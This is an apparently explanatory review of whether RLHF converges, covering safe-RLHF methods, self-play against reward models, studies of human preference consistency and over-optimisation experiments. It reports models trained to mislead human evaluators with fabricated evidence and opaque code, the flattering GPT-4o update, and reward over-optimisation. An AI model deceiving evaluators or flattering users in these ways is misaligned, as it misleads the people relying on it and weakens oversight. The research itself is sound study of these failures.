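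Two papers from 2026 add safety constraints. One of them, *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Kline and Wei, 2026), maximises helpfulness while keeping harmlessness above a threshold. Judges compare runs on both criteria and also say whether individual runs are acceptable, because comparisons alone cannot show whether a policy meets the threshold. The algorithm raises the weight on harmlessness when the policy is below the threshold and lowers it when the policy is above. It converges to the best policy that satisfies the constraint, not just to a point where the gradient is zero.

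During training, that algorithm may try policies that violate the constraint. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a method that prevents this with high probability, even for the nudged policies shown to judges. The method adds a penalty that grows without limit near the threshold, and it takes cautious steps. Its bound on the number of human judgements grows with the inverse eighth power of the permitted error. For an error of 0.1, that term is 100 million before constants. Both papers assume fixed reward and harmlessness functions behind the judgements, so neither solves the problem of cyclic preferences.

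### Objections to the game

The minimax winner may answer the same question differently each time. This is an obvious objection to it, but Munos and colleagues see it as an advantage. When three groups of similar size have conflicting preferences, a mixture of answers satisfies each group some of the time, while optimizing a reward model may produce only one answer because it scores slightly higher. They also show that, in their cyclic example, the equilibrium changes smoothly as the group sizes change.

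This smoothness is a feature of cycles, not of minimax winners in general. With only two answers, the winner switches from always giving one to always giving the other when the vote moves from 51–49 to 49–51. Swamy and colleagues criticise reward models for leaving half of a divided population unsatisfied, but the minimax winner does the same unless the vote is exactly tied. A random mixture can also give an answer a smaller share when that answer starts winning more often. In the example, when A's win rate over B rises from two-thirds to 70%, A's share falls from 33.3% to 31.25%. C's share rises instead, because C beats A, and B, which beats C, now loses to A more often.

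Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, object to using the average win rate because an answer that half the population loves and the other half hates can score the same as one that everybody finds acceptable. They replace the average with a measure that gives more weight to bad outcomes, and prove that the last iterate still converges if the KL penalty is strong enough. In the version they analyse in most detail, the bad outcomes are unfavourable comparisons with particular responses from the opponent. Protecting a minority of judges requires the more general version, which applies the same weighting across groups of people.

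Near-duplicates are less of a problem than they are for the Borda count. If a developer adds ten exact copies of C to the two-thirds cycle, the copies tie with each other and have the same results against A and B. The minimax winner still gives A and B a third each, and the copies share the remaining third in any proportions. The penalised equilibrium is more sensitive, because copies can raise C's total probability under the reference policy. If C has half of that probability because the model can phrase it in two ways, the equilibrium at a beta of 0.1 gives C 42%, as in the earlier table. If people slightly prefer one of the two phrasings, the minimax winner drops the other completely.

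Comparing responses also takes more evaluations than scoring them. A reward model scores eight responses to a prompt in eight evaluations, whereas comparing every pair takes 28. Swamy and colleagues reduce the work in robot tasks by comparing each new attempt with a queue of 10 to 100 recent ones. This doesn't work for chatbots because responses to different prompts aren't comparable. The policy instead has to produce at least two responses to every prompt.

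Finally, the game requires fixed preferences, just as the classical proofs require a fixed reward. The argument for the average policy assumes the same table of win probabilities in every round. If people's tastes drift, the minimax winner changes, but an average over all past policies gives responses to old tastes as much weight as responses to new ones. Cai and colleagues leave faster last-iterate convergence in time-varying games to future work. Judgements that depend on the policy cause trouble even in the simplest game. With the judges who tire of the more common answer, the minimax winner always gives the currently rarer one, so solving each new game exactly produces the same endless alternation as retraining without a penalty.

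## What experiments with people show about their judgements

The judges who tire of the more common answer and the people in the two-thirds cycle are hypothetical. Researchers have looked for both patterns in real judges, but seldom using the long answers that chatbots give. There is good evidence that people disagree with each other and with themselves, but much less evidence on how often one person's preferences form a cycle.

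### Feedback on a virtual dog

*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* reports the clearest test of policy-dependent feedback. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, were asked to train a virtual dog to cross a grid to a yellow goal as fast as possible without stepping on green cells. After every step, the trainer moved a slider between −50 and 50, with labels that ranged from scolding and a mild electric shock to praise and treats.

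The researchers told each trainer that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and scripted its behaviour to match for two episodes. A bad dog walked straight through the green cells, an alright dog took a detour around them, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. In the third episode, every dog took the detour, so its first step was the same for all trainers and only its record differed.

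| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean feedback | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 | 22.2 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

Trainers tended to reward the step when it followed bad behaviour and punish the same step otherwise. Feedback after bad behaviour differed significantly from feedback in each of the other two groups, which did not differ significantly from each other. If the reward depended only on the state and the action, its average would have been the same in all three groups.

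The results fit less well with the convergence proof for COACH, the algorithm in the same paper. The proof requires each rating to equal the action's advantage over the policy's usual behaviour. If a dog always takes the detour, taking it again has an advantage of 0, but trainers gave that step −18.3 on average. Perhaps they expected progress and punished the lack of it. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that ratings depend on the policy than that they equal the advantage.

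The trainers also rated single steps instead of comparing them, so the experiment does not show whether people's preferences between two actions can reverse, as the tired judges' preferences do.

### What people compare in a clip

In robot tasks, people usually compare clips that last several steps. The standard reward model assumes that they prefer the clip with the higher partial return, which is the total reward collected within it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge the quality of the decisions instead. They measure this by the clip's regret, which adds up how far each action falls short of the best one available. When actions have predictable results and there is no discounting,

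regret = V*(start) − [ partial return + V*(end) ]

where V* is the best total reward obtainable from a state onwards. Suppose every step costs 1 and the goal is four steps away. One clip shows an agent taking two steps towards the goal, and another shows it taking two steps away. Both have a partial return of −2. But the first has a regret of −4 − (−2 − 2) = 0 and the second a regret of −4 − (−2 − 6) = 4, so only the regret model predicts that people will prefer the first.

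To test the two models, Knox and colleagues taught people a delivery game on a grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and moves had small costs. After dropping participants who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 judgements from 50 people. Always predicting 50% gives an average loss of 0.69. The partial return model's loss was 0.62 and the regret model's was 0.57. The regret model predicted better, but still not well, since giving each actual choice a probability of about 57% would produce the same loss.

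The researchers had taught the participants the reward function, so the experiment shows how people turn a known reward into a judgement. It cannot show whether people have a definite reward in mind when nobody has given them one.

Regret compares actions with the best possible policy, so judgements based on it don't change as the learner improves. But the reward model wrongly treats them as judgements of partial return. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2024) shows that an algorithm making this assumption will learn the optimal advantage function, which is 0 for the best action in each state and negative for all others. Training on this function as if it were the reward does no harm if the function is exact, because no action earns more than 0 and the best action always earns 0. A policy therefore gets the highest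 possible return only by always choosing a best action.

Small errors in the learned function can spoil this result. If it overrates the best action by 0.1 in each of four states that form a loop, each lap gives a reward of 0.4, and a learner with no discounting will circle forever instead of finishing the task. Subtracting the highest score in each state from all the scores there prevents this. In 90 small grid worlds, a policy trained on the corrected scores behaved exactly like one that picked the highest-scoring action. The comparisons in these tests came from the regret formula, not from people. In the one-step chatbot set-up, the two models make the same predictions because two answers to one prompt start from the same state and nothing follows them.

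The way researchers ask also affects the judgements. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments that used a similar delivery game and assigned people to groups at random. In an experiment with 124 people, showing each clip's partial return or regret made choices follow the displayed number more closely. Changing only the question had a smaller effect. With nine people per group, asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved choices significantly towards partial return. Asking which path reflected better decision-making made no significant difference, perhaps because people already leaned towards regret.

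In a version of the game with unpredictable tunnels, a question meant to direct attention to expected outcomes moved people's judgements towards regret instead. Everyone in these experiments had learned the same reward, so the wording of the question was itself a hidden context. Getting people to follow the assumed model does not guarantee a better result either. The researchers trained ten people to judge by partial return, and they did so, but their comparisons produced worse policies than those of an untrained group. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the unknown level of the reward. In a game that can end early, changing the reward from −1 to +1 per step leaves every comparison between clips of equal length the same but makes avoiding the goal the best policy.

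### Can one person prefer in a circle?

The classic evidence for preference cycles comes from gambles. Suppose A is a 30% chance of winning $5.00, B a 35% chance of $4.75 and C a 40% chance of $4.50. Someone might ignore a difference of five percentage points in the odds and take the bigger prize, but notice a difference of ten points and take the better odds. This person would choose A over B, B over C and C over A.

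In 1969, the psychologist Amos Tversky repeatedly offered gambles of this type to eight people over five sessions. Because people do not always repeat their choices, he tested weak stochastic transitivity, which requires anyone who chooses x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time, to choose x over z at least half the time. He concluded that some participants violated this condition, and argued that inconsistency alone could not explain the violations.

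Tversky selected the eight participants because they had shown signs of intransitivity in a preliminary test, so they were not a random sample. In *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007) add that his analysis did not allow each participant to have a different true order of preference.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober raised a more basic objection in *Transitivity of preferences* (2011). Three groups of judges with consistent rankings can together produce the two-thirds cycle, and so can one person whose ranking changes between three equally common moods. This person's choices are consistent at every moment but violate weak stochastic transitivity over many repetitions.

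Regenwetter and colleagues therefore test whether any mixture of rankings could have produced the choices. Since no ranking agrees with more than two of the three preferences in a cycle, every mixture must satisfy

P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2

and the same inequality for the reverse cycle. The person with three moods reaches exactly 2, the most that any set of moods can explain. The statistical question is then whether the observed frequencies exceed 2 by more than sampling error allows. Regenwetter and colleagues applied the test to many of the studies that had set out to produce cycles, and found the data consistent with transitive preferences.

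A person can pass this test and still have cyclic preferences. Someone who always prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, but presses the wrong button a third of the time, also produces frequencies of two-thirds. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, criticises the assumption that people draw a new ranking for every choice. Under that assumption, a person whose ranking depends on mood produces this cycle in about 30% of sets of three choices (two-thirds cubed), as often as the person who presses the wrong button. If a mood lasts for the whole session, the moody person never gives cyclic answers, but the person who presses the wrong button still produces the cycle about 30% of the time. Birnbaum asks every question at least twice in a session, estimates the error rate from the contradictions, and analyses whole patterns of answers instead of separate frequencies.

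According to *Risky decision making*, several later attempts to replicate Tversky's study did not find his pattern. But Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, found cycles using lotteries designed to produce them. For example, lottery A could pay 2, 4 or 9 with equal probability, B could pay 1, 6 or 8, and C could pay 3, 5 or 7. Each pays 5 on average, but A pays more than B in five of the nine possible combinations, B more than C in five, and C more than A in five. Someone who picks the lottery more likely to pay more will therefore choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. In Butler and Pogrebna's experiment, a cycle was sometimes the most common pattern of choices, and they argue that random variation around transitive preferences does not explain this.

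A person's choices can contain few cycles even when their preferences are not transitive. Someone who tosses a coin to choose between each pair of three options will give a consistent ranking 75% of the time. Rubinstein and Segal (2012) make the more general point that various random choice procedures produce few cycles even though there is no stable ranking behind them.

So some people have cyclic preferences, at least between lotteries designed to produce them. We can infer little from this about how often people have cyclic preferences between, say, three explanations of photosynthesis.

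### Cycles in data for language models

Most chatbot datasets cannot be used to determine whether people's preferences form cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. People typically judge each pair only once, and contractors who rank a whole set of responses, as they did for InstructGPT, cannot report a cycle. Most of the cycle rates published in 2026 are for language models acting as judges.

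Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, tested LLM judges on long answers to questions and found cycles in 4.7% to 15.3% of triples, depending on the model. Random choices would produce cycles in 25% of triples. Averages can hide bad cases. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) had four models compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. Depending on the judge, between 33% and 50% of the documents had at least one cycle among their 56 triples. In the worst case, 17 of the 56 triples (30.4%) were cyclic, out of a possible maximum of 20.

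Those four judges were older models, and more capable ones seem to be more consistent. Across 20 models, *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) found a correlation of −0.67 between a model's general capability and its probability of choosing in a cycle. Part of this correlation was due to position bias. A judge that always picks the first option will choose A from A and B, B from B and C, and C from C and A, which forms a cycle. Without the six most biased models, the correlation was −0.60.

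The argument about moods also appears in work on language models. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) explains apparent cycles in a model's choices as a mixture of several transitive rankings, and *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) uses the mixture test to check whether such a mixture could explain choices between moral principles. Results from language models cannot replace measurements of people, who have different biases and do not read every answer to the end.

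A group's majority preferences can be cyclic even when no member's preferences are. If three judges each rank three answers at random, the chance of a majority cycle is 1 in 18. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that the chance of at least one cycle approaches certainty exponentially fast as the number of answers grows. The simplest version of the theorem assumes that all rankings are equally likely, which is unrealistic when some answers are plainly wrong. The result is therefore a reason to expect majority cycles among answers of similar quality, but it does not show how common they are.

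### What an agreement rate can and cannot tell

Disagreement is much easier to measure, and the rates vary widely with the task and the judges. In *Play Favorites* (2025), three raters from a specially trained in-house team all gave the same score 81% of the time, but most of the scores were alike, so they would often have agreed by chance. In Wu's *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 online participants agreed with the existing labels in the HH-RLHF dataset only 56.1% of the time. The dataset's creators had reported 63% agreement between themselves and their annotators. The rate for the InstructGPT labellers was about 73%.

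None of these figures shows why people disagree. For example, very different pools of annotators could choose answer A over answer B 80% of the time.

| Pool of annotators | Two people agree | One person agrees with their own earlier choice |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses A 80% of the time | 68% | 68% |
| Four-fifths always choose A, the rest always B | 68% | 100% |
| Three-quarters choose A 95% of the time, the rest 35% | 68% | 82% |

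Agreement between people and the share of votes for A are the same in each pool, so only asking the same people again can distinguish the cases.

The convergence proofs still hold if annotators make random errors, but if annotators consistently disagree with each other, the proofs hold only when each judgement comes from a randomly chosen member of a fixed pool. That condition fails if one person judges a whole conversation, or if new annotators replace the pool between rounds.

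*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports one of the few recent tests of whether people agree with their own earlier judgements of chatbot responses. Participants compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Some of the answers were written with access to personal information and some without. Ten participants came back three days later and judged the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68.0%. The rate was 73.9% when they had originally called one answer much better, and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better.

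A self-agreement of 68% is what one would expect if people chose their favourite 80% of the time and their two choices were independent. That is a lot of noise, but the estimate is rough. With 75 comparisons, the margin of error is about 11 points either way, and the gap between strong and weak preferences could be due to chance. Switching to "about the same" also counted as disagreement, so not every mismatch was a reversal. Three days is also long enough for a person's standards to change, and one repetition cannot distinguish such a change from a slip.

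People's judgements are more consistent in other tasks. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale and later rated some pairs again in reverse order. Every repeated rating was within one point of the original. This may be because similarity is easier to judge than quality.

Some researchers now build repetition into data collection. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), which studies how people want household robots to behave, had all participants repeat the same 20 scenarios. It gives less weight to people who contradict themselves, to reduce noise while preserving real differences between people. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) analyses contracts that pay annotators according to their self-agreement. Self-agreement shows that an annotator is applying a stable standard, but that standard may differ from the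 one the developers intended. For example, an annotator could score well by always preferring the longer answer or by consistently reading "helpful" as "informative".

### Order, wording and scales

Some of the variation between repetitions is systematic. Wu cites an old experiment in which shoppers examined four identical pairs of stockings and chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, though none of them mentioned position as a reason. However, *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), a study of how annotators read chatbot responses, found no bias towards the response shown first or second. Annotators who went back and forth between the two responses at least twice disagreed with others more often, which suggests that they found the choice hard.

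Showing people the same pair again in reverse order tests for order effects, but they may remember what they chose. For this reason, *FiRE* (2026), a study of machine translation, tested only language models for position bias. Memory also inflates how often people agree with their own earlier choices. A short gap between repetitions therefore makes them look too consistent, while a long gap gives them time to really change their minds.

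The best figures on how wording affects people's judgements come from Ghafouri and colleagues. They found three pairs of prompts with the same meaning but different wording in a dataset where people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The same person's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 15 points in 29.2% of cases and by more than 30 points in 16.7%. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. Three pairs are few, and a careful reader might see a difference in meaning in some of them that the researchers did not.

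Repeating identical items avoids that problem. One annotator rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 such repeated items, all with ratings that differed by at least 15 points, and judged that in 25 of them the annotator probably had no real preference. Because they selected the items for these differences, the sample illustrates inconsistency but can't be used to estimate how common it is.

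When Ghafouri and colleagues split annotators in half by consistency, the less consistent half gave harm ratings that were 13.2 points lower on average. Careless mistakes alone could produce part of this gap. If most prompts deserve a rating near 100, such mistakes can only lower the average.

Asking people to compare instead of rate removes one source of disagreement, which is that they use rating scales differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, some annotators averaged 2.30 out of 5 and others 3.65, and the share of extreme scores ranged from 10% to 81%. When the annotators compared pairs, these differences mattered less, and the correlation between each person's ranking and the group's rose from 0.71–0.87 to 0.78–0.92. But people's ratings and rankings can contradict each other. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found that the ratings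 of two responses were further apart when they agreed with the ranking than when they contradicted it, as one would expect if most contradictions occur when people see little difference between the responses.

In Wu's main experiment, participants chose between two responses and then explained their choice on a page that sometimes showed the rejected response as the one they had chosen. They did not notice the swap in 91% of 200 such trials, and many praised features of the response they had rejected. People can have good reasons for a choice and still forget a minute later which of two unfamiliar texts they picked, so this result does not show that the original choices were random. Wu did not ask participants to repeat their choices, which would have tested this directly.

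Averages can be very stable even when individuals are unreliable. *LLMAdBench* (2026) collected comparisons of advertisements placed in chatbot responses, split them at random into halves and estimated people's preferences from each half. The two sets of estimates matched closely, with a reliability of 0.966 for unlabelled advertisements and 0.975 for labelled ones. Random errors largely cancel in such averages, but an effect of wording or layout would remain because it influences both halves in the same way, and it would make the results look more reliable.

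## What training runs and deployed systems show

To check whether training goes wrong in the ways the theory predicts, researchers need to know what the judges want. They can only estimate this for people, so many experiments replace the people with a program. In language model experiments, the program is usually a large reward model, called the gold reward model. It picks the better response from each pair, a smaller reward model learns from its choices, and the policy trains against the smaller model. The researchers then score the policy's responses with the gold model.

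The most common failure is over-optimisation, in which the policy's score on the small model keeps rising while its gold score falls. This contradicts only the third claim about convergence, that the resulting policy is what people want. An over-optimised policy may still be very close to the best one for the reward it was trained on.

### Four rounds of retraining

Wolf and colleagues, who applied the theory of stable models to repeated RLHF, also ran the loop on a small scale. Their policy had 410 million parameters, their reward models had 70 or 160 million, and the gold model had 7 billion. In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model chose between them. The researchers then trained a new reward model on the choices and trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps. They ran nearly every configuration with eight random seeds.

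In the first round, the gold score collapsed, dropping below zero once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point passed about 200. The KL penalty was too weak to prevent this, since a divergence of 200 reduced the reward by only 0.02 points. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model and moved just as far still had positive gold scores. The gap between the two reward models' scores shrank each round, but the gains became small after the third, and some over-optimisation remained in every configuration.

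The best results came from training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far. This worked partly because the model had more data, four times as much by the fourth round. But reward models trained only on the latest batch also did much better than those of the first round, so comparisons from a recent policy help too. Keeping the old data should also steady the loop. In round four the latest batch makes up only a quarter of the data, so the reward model tends to change less than if it learned from that batch alone. Moving the policy only halfway in each round had a similar effect in the example of the tired audience.

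Wolf and colleagues compared three starting points for the policy in each round. The original model, trained only by imitation, was the most reliable. The previous round's final policy was the worst. Policies that started from it over-optimised again in the second round, and their average gold scores were no higher than zero in the third and fourth. The third was partway between the previous round's starting point and its final policy. Policies that started there improved steadily, especially with the larger reward model, but the runs that had gone most badly wrong did not recover.

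Over-optimisation only partly explains why some policies never recovered. They had also lost much of their randomness, so they seldom tried anything new and had little to learn from. They had probably settled on suboptimal behaviour even for the reward in use, which would contradict the second claim as well as the third.

The gold model is a single fixed function, so its preferences cannot form cycles, drift or change in response to the policy. Only the responses it compares change between rounds. The experiment therefore tests the mildest form of policy dependence. Retraining helped in that case, although the loop was not guaranteed to converge.

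### Judges that make mistakes

Random errors should be the least harmful kind of inconsistency. If occasional mistakes are equally likely on every pair, they pull all Borda counts towards a half but don't change their order. With unlimited comparisons of all pairs, a sufficiently flexible reward model would therefore rank the responses as it would without the errors. Real datasets are limited, however, and errors in them make the learned ranking less accurate.

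*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), an early benchmark, trained simulated robots on two walking tasks and two manipulation tasks. It used each task's known reward to build a perfect judge and five flawed ones.

| Judge | Flaw |
|---|---|
| Mistaken | Gives the opposite answer 10% of the time |
| Noisy | Follows the Bradley-Terry model, so close calls are nearly random |
| Short-sighted | Gives earlier steps less weight, about a third for a step ten places before the end |
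| Skipping | Refuses to compare two clips if both are poor |
| Undecided | Calls near-ties equal |

Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE, which relabels old rewards after each refit, and an updated version of the 2017 method by Christiano and colleagues. Both learned fairly well from the perfect, skipping and undecided judges, but often did poorly with the mistaken and noisy ones. On a task with a four-legged robot, the skipping and undecided judges were more useful than the perfect one. The perfect judge must pick a winner however small the difference, which may lead the reward model to exaggerate trivial differences. The paper reports the scores the robots reached after learning levelled off, so bad labels mostly led to worse final policies rather than endless oscillation.

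Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, ran a similar test on a language model with 1.4 billion parameters. They flipped 25% of the gold model's labels, roughly the rate at which human annotators disagree. Policies trained against a single reward model over-optimised with both flipped and clean labels, so inconsistent judgements can't be the only cause.

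Their remedy was to train five reward models on the same data from different random starting points, then give each response the lowest of its five scores. A variant took the average score and subtracted a penalty for disagreement between the models. They first used these scores to pick the best of up to 12,500 responses to a prompt. Compared with a single reward model, the five together raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with flipped ones. An average still rises when one model badly overrates a response, and averaging the five scores led to over-optimisation with flipped labels, though it was enough with clean ones.

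Training the policy with proximal policy optimization gave similar results. With a penalty weight (beta) of 0.01, both cautious scores prevented over-optimisation without noticeably reducing performance. Preventing it with a single reward model required a beta of 0.2, which made the final policy considerably worse.

Swamy and colleagues found a case where a reward model helps. When they randomly flipped preferences in simulated robot tasks, their self-play method matched the reward-model baseline on some tasks and did noticeably worse on others. Self-play bases each attempt's reward directly on the judge's preferences, whereas a reward model fitted to many preferences averages out some of the errors.

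### Three populations and a cycle

Swamy and colleagues also created judges whose combined preferences form the same cycle as in the earlier examples. The judges fall into three groups, and each group cares about only one pair of the three options. The first group prefers B to C, the second C to A, and the third A to B. If the groups are equally large, the favoured option in each pair gets all of one group's votes and half of the other two groups' votes, or two-thirds in total.

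If the groups differ in size, the minimax winner chooses each option as often as the size of the group that has no opinion about it. With groups of 50%, 30% and 20%, it chooses A half the time, B 30% of the time and C 20%. B has the highest Borda count, but a policy that always chose B would lose to A in 60% of comparisons.

The researchers ran self-play and a reward-model baseline for 50 million steps each across a range of group sizes. The average of self-play's choices over the whole run was very close to the minimax winner. The baseline typically ended up choosing a single option.

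The baseline could converge on the wrong policy or fail to converge, depending on its settings. In the reported runs, the researchers refitted the reward model after every 16 policy updates and used a randomness bonus a hundred times larger than the one in self-play. With a smaller bonus and less frequent refits, the policy converged early on an arbitrary option. More frequent refits, which in theory should bring the method closer to self-play, made learning unstable.

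In another experiment, a simulated four-legged robot walks on a flat surface, and the judge compares where two runs end. Each run loses to runs that end slightly further round the centre in one direction, so whatever the end point, some other end point always beats it. A smaller part of the judgement rewards distance from the centre, up to a limit of 10. By symmetry, the minimax winner should spread its end points evenly around a circle. In all ten random seeds, the policy instead favoured one direction at a time, and that direction kept shifting, so the end points traced full circles with a radius of about 10 over 60 million steps. The average behaviour matched the minimax winner, but the current policy never settled.

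On tasks where the judge followed a known reward, Swamy and colleagues also froze the reward model partway through training. Freezing it consistently lowered the baseline's performance, in line with what Christiano and colleagues found in 2017.

### Missing criteria and missing history

Siththaranjan and colleagues' experiments include a small synthetic example in which the harm from hidden context is easy to calculate. The options are the numbers from 0 to 1. An option a below 0.8 is always worth a. An option a of 0.8 or more is worth either 2a or nothing, depending on a hidden coin toss. Each option is therefore worth a on average, so the best option is 1.

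The reward model's scores instead closely followed the Borda count. For an option a below 0.8, that count is a + 0.1, which approaches 0.9 as a nears 0.8. For a higher option, it is (a + 0.1) / 2, which is at most 0.55. A policy that maximized such scores would choose an option just below 0.8 and lose about 0.2 on average, however many comparisons the judges made.

In the real data, the hidden context was whether raters had judged helpfulness or harmlessness. Training on each kind of judgement separately shows the preferences that a single score has to combine.

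| Training data | Prefers the harmful response to a jailbreak | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model comes fairly close to the first on helpfulness, but it still scores a harmful response higher about seven times as often as the second does. Training against it could converge without difficulty to a policy that the harmlessness raters would reject. This is a prediction, since the experiment trained only reward models.

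Swamy and colleagues trained policies on judgements that depended on information the reward model lacked. Their judge preferred runs in which a robot earned as much reward as possible while staying within a fixed limit in the last quarter. To earn more than four times that limit over the whole run, the robot had to exceed it in an earlier quarter and then hold back in the last. The reward model scored individual states and actions without knowing when they occurred, and policies trained against it often struggled to pass that total. Policies trained by self-play, using judgements of whole runs, passed it consistently.

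### Approval without correctness

The evidence from real judges is harder to interpret. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models with about 7 billion parameters on two tasks whose answers the researchers could check. One task was to choose between two answers to a question about a long story and argue for the choice. The other was to write a short program.

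The question-answering model was trained against two reward models, one learned from general chatbot comparisons and the other from people's evaluations of answers and arguments in this kind of task. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests. No human gave feedback during training. Afterwards, 35 evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program.

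| Task | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained models' programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote more varied tests, so they had not become careless. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the case, so a few gullible people did not account for the results. The trained models made up more convincing evidence for wrong answers and wrote programs that were harder to read. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests. The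 program the model wrote before training passed 58.3% of them, but the evaluator caught its error.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models directly for correctness, accuracy rose and the models misled people far less often. This suggests that the problem came from the reward rather than the optimiser.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that faults in the experiment produced much of the effect. In the full article, on the blog of the machine learning conference ICLR, they report that the training code had cut the stories from an average of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to fewer than 500. They checked the shortened stories with GPT-4o and found that 86–88% no longer contained enough information to answer the question. A policy that guessed on those questions and answered the rest correctly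 would score only about 57%, so accuracy had little room to rise. The reward models did not receive the stories.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains most of the lack of progress, but the choice of model or prompt also mattered. They did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain on the other two cases. In the programming task, they found that the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

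Another version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original team. The team defends the cuts as common in popular training software and says it deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long text.

That defence would be stronger if the original paper had described the restriction. Even so, the experiment illustrates hidden context well. Whether an answer is right depends on the story, and a reward model without the story can only score how convincing the argument sounds, so a policy can earn high reward by learning to sound convincing. The results show that this kind of training can make wrong answers more persuasive to real people. They are much weaker evidence of how often this happens when the reward model has the information it needs.

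### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model was too eager to please users. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI as writing that its changes had "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal". A made-up example shows how this can change a model's behaviour even if training is stable and finds the best policy for the reward it is given. Suppose a frank answer scores 1 on the primary reward and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.7 and 0.9. If ratings make up 30% of the total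 reward, the frank answer scores higher overall, by 0.82 to 0.76. At 45%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.79 to 0.73.

OpenAI had warning signs. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off". OpenAI's offline evaluations had not detected the problem, and users had responded well in A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on different groups of users. The A/B tests had the same weakness as the new reward, because both relied on what users liked in the short term. OpenAI later said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

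*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement about the update it withdrew, says that with 500 million weekly users, "a single default can't capture every preference". This describes the problem of pooled judgements, but the incident doesn't show that pooling caused the flattery. Training might have favoured flattery even if every user had the same tastes, as long as they rated answers on first impressions. Because OpenAI withdrew the model, the incident also doesn't show whether users would have tired of the flattery and rated it lower, which would have been policy-dependent feedback.

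In a more controlled test of changing one of several rewards, Xu trained a 72-billion-parameter model on three kinds of prompts, each with its own reward model. Slightly changing the safety reward model led to large differences on many safety and human-value benchmarks. Removing about 200 ambiguous prompts from the training data while keeping the original reward models also had a large effect. Xu sees these results as support for his theory that small changes in reward can cause abrupt changes in policy. However, he compares single runs, and two runs with identical rewards might also differ because of random sampling. Repeating each run with several seeds would show how much of the difference comes from the reward.

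### Settled, or only stopped

No finite run can prove convergence, because convergence depends on what would happen if training continued forever. A run can show that a policy is still changing, as it did with the circling robot, but a flat reward curve doesn't show that the policy has stopped changing. In self-play, for example, a policy's average reward against itself is always one half, even while its choices keep cycling.

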